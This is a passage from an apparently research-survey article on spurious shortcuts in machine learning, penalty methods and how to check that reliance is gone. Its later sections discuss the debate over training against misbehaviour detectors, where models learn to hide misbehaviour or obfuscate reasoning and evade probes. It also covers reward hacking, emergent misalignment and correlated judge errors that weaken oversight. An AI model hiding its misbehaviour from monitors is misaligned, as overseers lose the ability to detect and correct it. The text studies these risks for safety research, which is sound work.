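Any list of undesired features that developers draw up may leave some out. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. One such feature went unnoticed for years in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many of its pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

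They used UrbanCars to measure what happens when developers have labels for only one of two undesired features. One method they tested, subsampling, trains on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of pictures in every labelled group. Another, group DRO, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Neither uses a side model, but both need the same labels as an adversary. The table again shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

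| Training method | Labelled features | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

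With labels for the object alone, subsampling removed the accuracy drop from misleading objects but roughly quadrupled the drop from misleading backgrounds. Subsampling with labels for both features prevented this, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because the balanced dataset was so small. The rarest combination, with both features misleading, made up only 0.25% of the training pictures.

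Li, Evtimov and colleagues call this a game of Whac-A-Mole, in which suppressing one shortcut amplifies reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of their interaction as unknown. Alavi has since proposed an explanation using a simplified model in which the features are independent given the label and the classifier is the best possible logistic regression. A feature that matches the label with probability q then adds log(q/(1 − q)) to the right answer's score when it matches the label and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't. The classifier is correct if the total is positive.

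Suppose the core feature matches the label 85% of the time, the background 90% and a watermark 80%. Their contributions are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. The table gives the total for examples where the core feature matches the label.

| Misleading feature | Nothing suppressed | Watermark suppressed | Background suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | +0.92 | −0.46 | +3.12 |
| Watermark only | +2.55 | +3.93 | +0.35 |
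| Both | −1.85 | −0.46 | +0.35 |

Suppressing only the watermark makes the classifier wrong whenever the background is misleading, including cases it used to get right because the watermark was helpful. The total for the worst group still improves, from −1.85 to −0.46. Suppressing only the background makes every total positive, because the core feature is stronger than the remaining watermark. In this model, the list of undesired features can be incomplete as long as the core feature outweighs everything left off it, but developers can't check this for features they haven't thought of.

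The model also gives reason to doubt the word "amplifies". The classifier gives the background exactly the same weight before and after the watermark is suppressed. It makes more mistakes afterwards because the watermark no longer outweighs a misleading background. A larger drop in accuracy, such as those on UrbanCars, could come from either this or heavier use of the background.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in deep networks too. In an experiment on photographs of birds, suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures in which only the background was misleading, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%. Suppressing the background as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, pictures of cats and dogs contained eight artificial shortcuts. Suppressing four of them did not make the network ignore the other four, and accuracy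 fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only those other four were misleading.

### A penalty for several known features

One response is to train a separate side model to predict each feature on the list from the picture. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) does this in a method called GMBM. During the first stage of training, GMBM adds the side models' representations to the main model's representation before the final layer, giving more weight to those that resemble it most. This reduces the need for the main model to represent the undesired features itself.

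In the second stage, the final layer receives only the main model's representation h. The frozen side models now supply directions for a penalty, which training adds to the task loss L:

λ · Σ_j (∇_h L · l_j)².

Here l_j is the part of side model j's representation that is orthogonal to h, and λ is 0.01. The penalty is large when a small shift of h in the direction of an undesired feature would change the loss. Like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, it limits only the effect of small changes, so Dwivedi and colleagues' description of it as enforcing provable invariance is too strong.

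GMBM performed well on the features it had labels for. One test used handwritten digits whose foreground and background colours were both strongly tied to the digit in training. At the strongest setting, accuracy on unbiased test data was 25.5% with ordinary training, 69.5% with the best earlier method and 74.6% with GMBM. Another test was to predict gender from photographs of faces without relying on lipstick or heavy makeup. On photographs that went against the usual pattern, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 94.5% for lipstick and from 84.7% to 92.0% for makeup.

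GMBM needs a label for every undesired feature on every training picture. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a heavy burden outside curated datasets. They suggest searching for unknown features automatically and passing them to the same penalty, but leave this to future work. Every feature in their accuracy tests was also on the list used in training, so the tests didn't measure whether GMBM would make a network more vulnerable to an unlabelled feature.

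## How to tell whether the reliance has gone

The penalty drops whenever the side model finds less of the undesired feature. The main model may have stopped relying on the feature, or it may now rely on it in a way that the side model doesn't measure. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, for example, did no better than chance, but a new classifier could still recover authors' race from the same network. To tell the two cases apart, developers need a check that training did not optimise.

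### Goodhart's law

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Even a good measure can mislead when developers select strongly on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 trained models vary evenly from 0 (complete reliance on the feature) to 10 (none). A side model scores 990 of them correctly and gives the other 10, chosen at random, 10 points too many. If developers keep the 100 models with the highest scores, they get the 10 overrated models and the best 90 of the rest, and the true average is 9.1. If they keep only the top 10, all of them are overrated and the true average is 5, no better than picking at random. Training with a strong penalty is more like keeping only the top 10, because it keeps changing the model in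 whatever way lowers the penalty.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. When G and ξ have equal variances, about half of any gain in M is real, however high M goes. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors are much more common, and G and M become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. A side model that is accurate on average can therefore be a bad target, and an ordinary accuracy test may include too few of the rare, large errors to reveal this.

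### Shifted test sets

Accuracy on a shifted test set is a useful check because the penalty doesn't depend on it, but if developers use it to choose their settings, they are optimising for it too.

Teney and colleagues found this problem in research on VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about pictures. Its creators sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, then split them into training and test sets so that answers common in one tend to be rare in the other. Teney and colleagues exploited this with a program that ignores the picture. It looks up the question's type and picks an answer at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the answers' frequencies in training. If 80% of the training answers were "yes" and 20% "no", it answers "no" 80% of the time.

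They also tried two changes to an ordinary network. One discards the network's first choice and gives its second. The other pairs each question with a random picture during training and adds to the loss λ times the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, which discourages answers based on the question alone. The last column below gives accuracy on questions held out from the training data.

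| Method | Test: yes/no | Test: numbers | Test: other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| First choice crossed out | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| Random-picture penalty, λ = 5 | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| Random-picture penalty, λ = 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

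Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a network uses the picture. With λ = 12, the penalty gave the highest overall test accuracy (55.4%, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary network), but accuracy on the other questions, which are hard to guess, rose by only 0.2 points. With λ = 5, accuracy on those harder questions rose by two points, which is probably closer to the real improvement.

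A developer who chose λ by overall test accuracy would pick 12. Choosing settings on any test set inflates the result a little. If ten settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. On a shifted test set the inflation can be much larger, because the best setting depends on the direction of the shift, which the developer is not supposed to know.

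Clark and colleagues tuned their entropy term on the test sets, which they called an important caveat. They explained that none of their datasets came with development data containing a related but different shift. In figures collected by Teney and colleagues, the term raised the learned mixture's accuracy on VQA-CP by 16.5 points on number questions and 1.4 points on questions in the "other" category, and lowered it slightly on yes/no questions. Much of the term's benefit on this dataset was therefore on questions where it helps to avoid the common training answers.

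Researchers also usually measured ordinary accuracy by retraining on a dataset with more balanced answers, which hid the problem. Measured that way, the penalty with λ = 12 seems to lower accuracy by 2.7 points, but the same network loses 10.5 points on held-out questions from the original training data. Teney and colleagues recommend testing a single trained model on both kinds of data, concentrating on the questions that are hard to guess, and using several kinds and strengths of shift.

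### Whether the benchmarks resemble real data

Even without any tuning, a shifted test set may come from a dataset whose bias is unlike those developers face. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset's bias with two numbers. The *magnitude* of a feature value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall label distribution and the label distribution among examples with that value. The *prevalence* is the share of examples with a value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold.

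In the negation example, the presence and the absence of a negation word both have a magnitude of 0.51, so with a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 100%. If only 10% of the pairs contained a negation word, but 90% of those pairs and half of all pairs were still contradictions, the magnitude for pairs without a negation word would be 0.004, so the prevalence would be 10%.

The usual benchmarks resemble the first version. Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 100% in them, compared with 8% for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large photo collection, and 15% for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores. They examined only a handful of real datasets, but they showed that prevalence can be high only when the feature and the label are about equally common, which is unusual outside constructed data.

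The difference matters a lot for methods meant to find the undesired feature without labels. Kuang and colleagues tested several of them, including Learning from Failure, on coloured digits with different kinds of bias. The table shows their accuracy on balanced test data.

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, shuffled images for the side model |
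|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Strong and in every image | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Learning from Failure improved on ordinary training only with the kind of bias found in benchmarks. When most images have no misleading colour, the side model learns the shapes from them. The method then treats these images as easy and gives them little weight, although they are the best examples for the main model to learn from. Cutting the side model's images into patches and shuffling them destroys the shapes and avoids most of the damage. A bias-only model that receives only the undesired feature can't learn the shapes either, so it may not fail in the same way. But its gains may still be much larger on a benchmark where every example is biased than on ordinary data.

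### Newly trained probes

A newly trained probe checks the main model's internal activations instead of its answers. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on three datasets with several methods that use a side model. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to detect negation words or word overlap from its representations.

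Besides accuracy, they measured *compression*, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels without using the network's activations, divided by the number needed with a probe that reads them. The probe is trained on a growing part of the data. If it halves the number of bits, the compression is 2, and a higher value means the feature is easier to read from the activations. The table gives results for word overlap on MultiNLI. The last column is accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer.

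| Training method | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond BERT's general pretraining | 1.9 | 77.4% | Not tested |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product, with a side model given overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Reweighting, with a very small BERT as the side model | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The networks that did better when overlap was misleading also held more readable information about overlap, and stronger reweighting made that information even more readable. Across datasets and features, Mendelson and Belinkov found that improvement on the shifted test correlated positively with readability in six of seven comparisons, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation in MultiNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight training methods, and on SNLI two methods improved on HANS while making overlap slightly harder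 to read.

The networks became better at representing overlap, but their HANS accuracy nearly doubled, which is evidence that they depended on overlap less. They may need to recognise high overlap to judge such pairs more carefully, which would fit Joshi and colleagues' finding that networks keep representing features the task sometimes needs. The change was fairly specific to the targeted feature, since the networks did not become much better at representing nine other properties of sentences, such as tense. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that representing overlap better isn't necessarily bad. It could still matter if developers reuse the representation for another task, because a new final layer could learn to rely on overlap again.

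Developers trying to erase a protected attribute want new probes for it to fail, but those monitoring a model for deception need new probes to keep working.

### Success at the task

Another check is whether a model trained or selected with an internal signal does its actual job better. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tried this with Octo, a model that controls a simulated robot. It used features found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features varied with the task and its stages and, in a small pilot, with whether the robot succeeded. The experiment used them as a reward without retraining Octo. At each stage, the system generated several action sequences and chose the one with the highest reward.

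The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. Choosing sequences at random and choosing them with random features each also gave one success in four. Octo's ordinary policy succeeded in all four episodes, and a manual version of the sampling procedure succeeded in three. Four episodes are very few, and no method could have beaten the ordinary policy's four successes. Still, the study shows that a feature can correlate with success in recorded behaviour, and be easy to increase, without being a useful target.

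Success at the task can also rise together with the undesired behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task using reward models that judge camera images. With three such rewards, the robot succeeded more often but also failed more often by acting on the wrong object. Rewarding actual completion of the task raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. A developer who recorded only successes would have missed this difference. Counting wrong-object failures also missed part of it, because a robot could open both the right drawer and the wrong one and still succeed. The distance from the original policy, measured by KL divergence, was about the same for one of the harmful rewards as for rewards without this effect, so it could not reliably identify the problem either.

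### Training on a signal that is also needed for monitoring

These checks work best when training has not used them, and this is the basis of a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers object to training on any signal that developers may later need for finding out whether a model misbehaves. Zvi Mowshowitz, the author of thezvi, calls this "the most forbidden technique". The rule is to train on the model's final output and never on the techniques for analysing how the model produced it. Otherwise, in a passage that Brendan Long quotes in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique?*, "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". The argument can be set out in five premises, of which Mowshowitz leaves the last implicit:

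1. Developers need some technique that tells them when a model misbehaves.
2. A penalty based on that technique falls if the model behaves better, and also if it misbehaves in a way that the technique misses.
3. Training will often produce hidden misbehaviour, because it is easier to reach.
4. The technique then gives the same result for a good model and for one that hides its misbehaviour.
5. Nothing else can replace the technique, or its loss outweighs what the training gained.

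*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, by Matt MacDermott, gives a numerical example of the difference between training on a test and holding it back. Suppose that 10% of a developer's ideas for training produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. If developers train models without the test and discard those that fail, 50% of the models that pass are aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they put the test into the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, MacDermott expects the aligned share to stay at about 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that this second figure is a judgement about how training would go.

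Developers who hold back the test have to train more models. Only 18% of the models pass, so they need to train five or six on average to get one that passes. Holding back the test also helps less when aligned models are rare or the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on the test could also raise the share of aligned models. After the test, the odds that a model is aligned are

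odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test may lower the last ratio from 9 to 1, but this can be worthwhile if the first factor grows by more. The last row of the table gives a hypothetical example.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
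| Held back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on, misbehaviour only becomes hidden | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on, behaviour improves too | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but developers who train on the test can't use it to tell which of the last two rows describes their model, because every model in both rows passes. They need other evidence.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *Steering RL Training*, defends research on such training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. Nanda argues that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internal activations. Nanda also doubts that training will usually produce hidden misbehaviour. If a good way of doing the task is nearly as easy to learn as a bad one, a detector only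 has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. Nanda questions how much there is to lose so far, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as the final check.

Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, replies that the cases differ because developers need a held-out detector. Developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the obvious possibility is that it is now hidden there too, and they have no deeper level to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any method that works until someone proves that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

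Nanda answers that "internals" covers many techniques, and that one may still work when another fails. For example, a new probe might work after training against a frozen one. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because this pressures the model to become unreadable by any probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* also rejects a blanket ban, partly because a penalty on the reward does not push directly on the activations. However, one commenter on Nanda's post expected reward penalties to be worse, because evasion learned that way might work against more probes.

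*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against several kinds of detector and then fitted new linear probes to them. The new probes separated harmful from harmless examples nearly as well as probes on the original model did. Some later layers became harder to read, but only when the training probe had been continually retrained, as Nanda feared. This supports Nanda's case for frozen probes, but it shows only that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. They could still misbehave in a way that a new probe would miss.

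### What makes two signals independent

Everyone in the dispute could accept a penalty if developers had a second check whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If each check misses 10% of the models that still rely on the undesired feature, 1% of these models pass both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both checks miss the same models. After training on the first check, nearly every model passes it, so the second has to detect reliance in exactly the cases that the first missed. Developers can measure how well it does this by giving a model a known bad behaviour, training it against one check and testing whether the other detects what remains.

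Using several models as judges is no guarantee of independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label about 1,000 sentence pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Some of those pairs may simply have had the wrong label. But 51% of the errors on them consisted of calling a pair a contradiction when it wasn't one, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the data, so the judges seem to share a bias.

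The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Checking answers for consistency can expose some shared errors. If two judges agree that a statement is true and also agree that its negation is true, both are wrong about one of the two. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check can't detect a consistent shared error, because the judges never contradict themselves.

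A second signal is more likely to be independent if it differs from the first in its inputs as well as its method. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), new inputs can show that a model has memorised particular cases, but they won't expose a weakness in the judge if the same judge scores them. A new judge can expose that weakness, but testing it only on the old inputs won't reveal problems that appear on other inputs. In the negation example, developers could penalise the classifier with an adversary that takes the classifier's output as input, then check the classifier on new sentence pairs that people have edited and relabelled. But if the adversary's labels and the edits both came from the same list of negation words, neither signal would cover a word the list left out, such as "hardly".

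Developers can also destroy the held-back signal's independence by consulting it after every training run to decide what to try next. The signal then gradually becomes part of the training, as VQA-CP's test set did. For the 50% figure, MacDermott assumes that developers draw training ideas at random until a model passes. MacDermott concedes that real developers search more cleverly, but expects this to cause much less distortion than training on the signal directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends keeping a final test set untouched once the regular one has become part of development.

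## What the penalty costs, and methods that do without it

A penalty can stop a model from relying on an undesired feature and still make the model worse. Some loss of performance is unavoidable when the feature carries real information about the label, and a proof shows how much for penalties that require unconditional independence from the feature.

### A lower bound on errors

Suppose a disease affects 30% of people in one group and 10% in another. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. Developers train a classifier to predict who is ill, with a penalty that makes its yes-or-no answer independent of the group (demographic parity). Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the classifier's error rates in the two groups must then add up to at least the difference between the base rates, which is 20 percentage points here. This is the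 limit that Parikh and colleagues point out.

The proof is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, q₀ and q₁ the shares of each group that get a "yes", and ε₀ and ε₁ the error rates. If 30% of a group are ill and the classifier says "yes" to only 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general,

ε₀ ≥ |p₀ − q₀| and ε₁ ≥ |p₁ − q₁|.

Independence means that q₀ and q₁ are the same number, q. Adding the two inequalities gives

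ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The last step holds because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q can't be shorter than going directly.

| Share of each group that gets a "yes" | Lowest error, 30% group | Lowest error, 10% group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 40 points |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60 points |

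A classifier with access to every true answer could reach these figures, so the bound can't be tightened. At least one group has an error rate of 10% or more, but overall accuracy can still be high. If the group with the 30% base rate makes up nine tenths of the population, answering "yes" for 30% of each group gives an overall error of only 2%, all of it in the smaller group. The minimum error is lower when independence is only partial. If the two groups' shares of "yes" answers differ by 5 points, the error rates must add up to at least 15 points instead of 20.

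The bound doesn't apply to independence given the true label (equality of odds), because q₀ and q₁ may then differ. If the classifier says "yes" to a share t of the ill and a share f of the healthy in both groups, then

q₀ − q₁ = (t − f)(p₀ − p₁).

A perfect classifier has t = 1 and f = 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equality of odds even though it outputs "yes" for 30% of one group and 10% of the other. An imperfect classifier can lose accuracy under this condition, as the one in Zhang and colleagues' census test did. Zhao and Gordon also cite Chouldechova's theorem that when base rates differ, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier that satisfies equality of odds can't give equally reliable answers in both groups. For example, with t = 90% and f = 5%, a "yes" is right 89% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second.

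The errors in the bound matter only if the difference in base rates lasts. In the negation example, the bound is 80 points on the training set but zero on the shifted test set, where contradictions are equally common with and without a negation word. If a disease really is more common in one group, both the difference and the errors persist.

### Costs in practice

Zhao and Gordon measured the trade-off on census records, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained the adversary to predict a person's sex from the main model's last hidden layer. The error rates below are for ordinary test data, and the last column is the difference between the share of men and the share of women that the model classified as high-income.

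| Penalty weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Difference in "high income" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

A penalty weight of 0.1 did not reduce the difference, while a weight of 5 removed most of it and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Increasing the weight to 50 reduced the difference by only another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. By then, the overall error had risen from 15.7% to just under halfway towards 24.6%, the error of a model that always answers "low income". The bound explains little of this loss, because full independence requires the two error rates to add up to at least 19.7 points, and they already added up to 27.5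 without a penalty.

For each reinforcement learning run, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before any hacking had emerged. Runs with a higher ratio ended with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but a penalty that dominates the reward also raises the risk of evasion.

A strong penalty can also suppress core features that correlate with the undesired one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studied networks that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from these concepts, and it penalised any other information in the representation. As the penalty weight rose, the networks gradually predicted the concepts less accurately, probably because the penalty also suppressed features correlated with them, though most of the information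 about the concepts survived. Projection methods have the same difficulty. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier attempts to preserve useful information gave up the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the undesired feature.

A method can lower accuracy on data like the training set without damaging the model. In the negation example, replacing the negation rule with the classifier that judges by meaning lowers accuracy by five points on the training set and raises it by 35 on the shifted test set. But some methods lower accuracy more than they need to. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, observed that the existing methods for language tasks improved accuracy on shifted data but reduced it on ordinary data. Their method, which left the main model more incentive to learn from every training example,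 gained seven points on HANS, the word-overlap test set, and kept the original accuracy on ordinary data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) likewise reports that training on the product performed about as well as standard training.

### Supplying the undesired feature

A penalty on reliance takes effect only once the main model has started to rely on the feature. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, from the group behind MAVias, regard this as a basic limitation of adding terms to the loss. In presenting their method, *BAdd*, they argue that such terms correct a bias already in the model and often fail when there are several undesired features.

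Sarridis and colleagues start from ordinary training. Once a network has learned to read a digit's colour instead of its shape, its loss is close to zero on images where the colour matches and high on the few exceptions. A batch with exceptions pushes the network away from colour, which raises the loss on the next batch of matching images, so the network goes back to using colour. They showed these spikes in the loss by training mostly on matching images and inserting a few exceptions every 200 steps. The experiment explains why ordinary training gets stuck, but it doesn't prove that a penalty must fail, since a penalty would also oppose the return to colour.

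BAdd has three steps:

1. Train a side model to predict the undesired feature from the picture, or use labels for the feature directly.
2. Add the side model's representation b to the main model's representation h just before the final layer, and train the main model with the ordinary loss.
3. Remove b and retrain only the final layer, using h alone.

In the second step, the network already has the feature, so it gains little by extracting the feature again. The method is closer to a bias-only model than its description suggests. The final layer is linear, with weights W and constants ρ, so

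W(h + b) + ρ = Wh + Wb + ρ.

Adding Wb to the logits makes this a product of experts, as in MAVias, and the final layer learns how the feature predicts the label. This method has no λ to tune, but it puts the same kind of pressure on the model not to learn the feature.

Sarridis and colleagues compared BAdd with several methods that change the loss. The first three columns below show accuracy on test digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels. The last column shows accuracy at recognising gender in photographs that go against the usual pattern, such as those of men wearing lipstick.

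| Training method | One colour, 99% match | One colour, 99.9% match | Two colours, 99% match | Faces against the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 11.8% | 25.5% | 91.1% |
| Adversary (Learning Not to Learn) | 86.0% | 18.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learned mixture | 91.5% | 10.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| EnD, a penalty on representations | 94.8% | 59.5% | 25.7% | 91.0% |
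| FairKL, a penalty on similarities | 97.9% | 90.5% | 42.0% | 74.7% |
| BAdd | 98.1% | 91.7% | 69.5% | 95.1% |

With one undesired feature, BAdd was only about a point better than the best penalty. With two, it was much better, which supports part of the criticism. On the face photographs, the network did much worse with FairKL than with ordinary training, including in average accuracy over all groups, which fell from 95.2% to 82.7%. FairKL may have suppressed core features, but badly chosen settings could also explain the drop.

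BAdd also has drawbacks. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the background and the object were both misleading, compared with 5.9 points for Li, Evtimov and colleagues' method of editing pictures. But BAdd was less accurate on ordinary pictures (91.0% against 96.7%), so it still got fewer of the misleading pictures right (87.1% against 90.8%).

Developers need much the same knowledge for BAdd as for an adversary: labels for the feature, or another dataset on which to train a model that predicts it. The training data must also contain some exceptions. A penalty is the better choice when developers must meet a specific condition, such as the equal false positive rates that Google wanted, because BAdd neither measures nor enforces such a condition. Developers can also combine the two, as in GMBM.

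### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Language models often pick up undesired behaviour from *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller dataset. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions too. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 as a way to control what a model learns from such data. It requires developers to know which directions in the model's activations represent the undesired concept. For a single direction v of length 1, it replaces each activation vector h with

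h − (h · v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the projection gives (3, 0). The method also applies this projection in the backward pass, so the gradient can't train the model to use that direction. The method has no score that the model could improve by hiding the concept, and the fine-tuning data needs no labels. But the model can still learn the behaviour through other directions, and any core feature that shares the direction is lost during training.

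*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others in nine experiments. In each, the fine-tuning data showed a desired and an undesired trait together. For example, one dataset contained dangerous sports advice in French, and the aim was a model that answered in French without becoming misaligned. On average, concept ablation was worse at keeping the desired trait while suppressing the undesired one than methods that request or induce the undesired trait during training. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text did worst, even with the best of three weights for each experiment. The differences between methods varied a lot across experiments, and the averages have wide margins of error.

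That result doesn't count against penalties built with a side model, because a KL penalty discourages every kind of change and Riché and colleagues tested no targeted penalty. Unlike a fixed projection, an adversary trained alongside the main model can follow the feature into new directions. Ablation is simpler when developers have a reliable direction for the feature and want to avoid training against a detector.

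### Requesting the behaviour in the training prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts to include a request for the undesired behaviour and leaves the training answers unchanged. After training, developers use ordinary prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals.

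They suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 95% of the time when instructed to. The gradient that makes Spanish more likely has size 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The prompt plays the same role as a bias-only model, since it accounts for the pattern that the main model should not learn.

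Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a spurious correlation. They trained a language model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less, while the test data reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, at least with the best wording. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse.

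Developers must be able to describe the behaviour in words, and the model must be able to follow the description. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But the effect of a prompt's wording could be hard to predict. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

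After inoculation prompting, some prompts can often still trigger the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers or including written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when the model's internal state was similar to its state during training. A variant that teaches the model an invented word for the unwanted context has the same weakness, according to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Another variant, described in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), leaked less than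 the standard method in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

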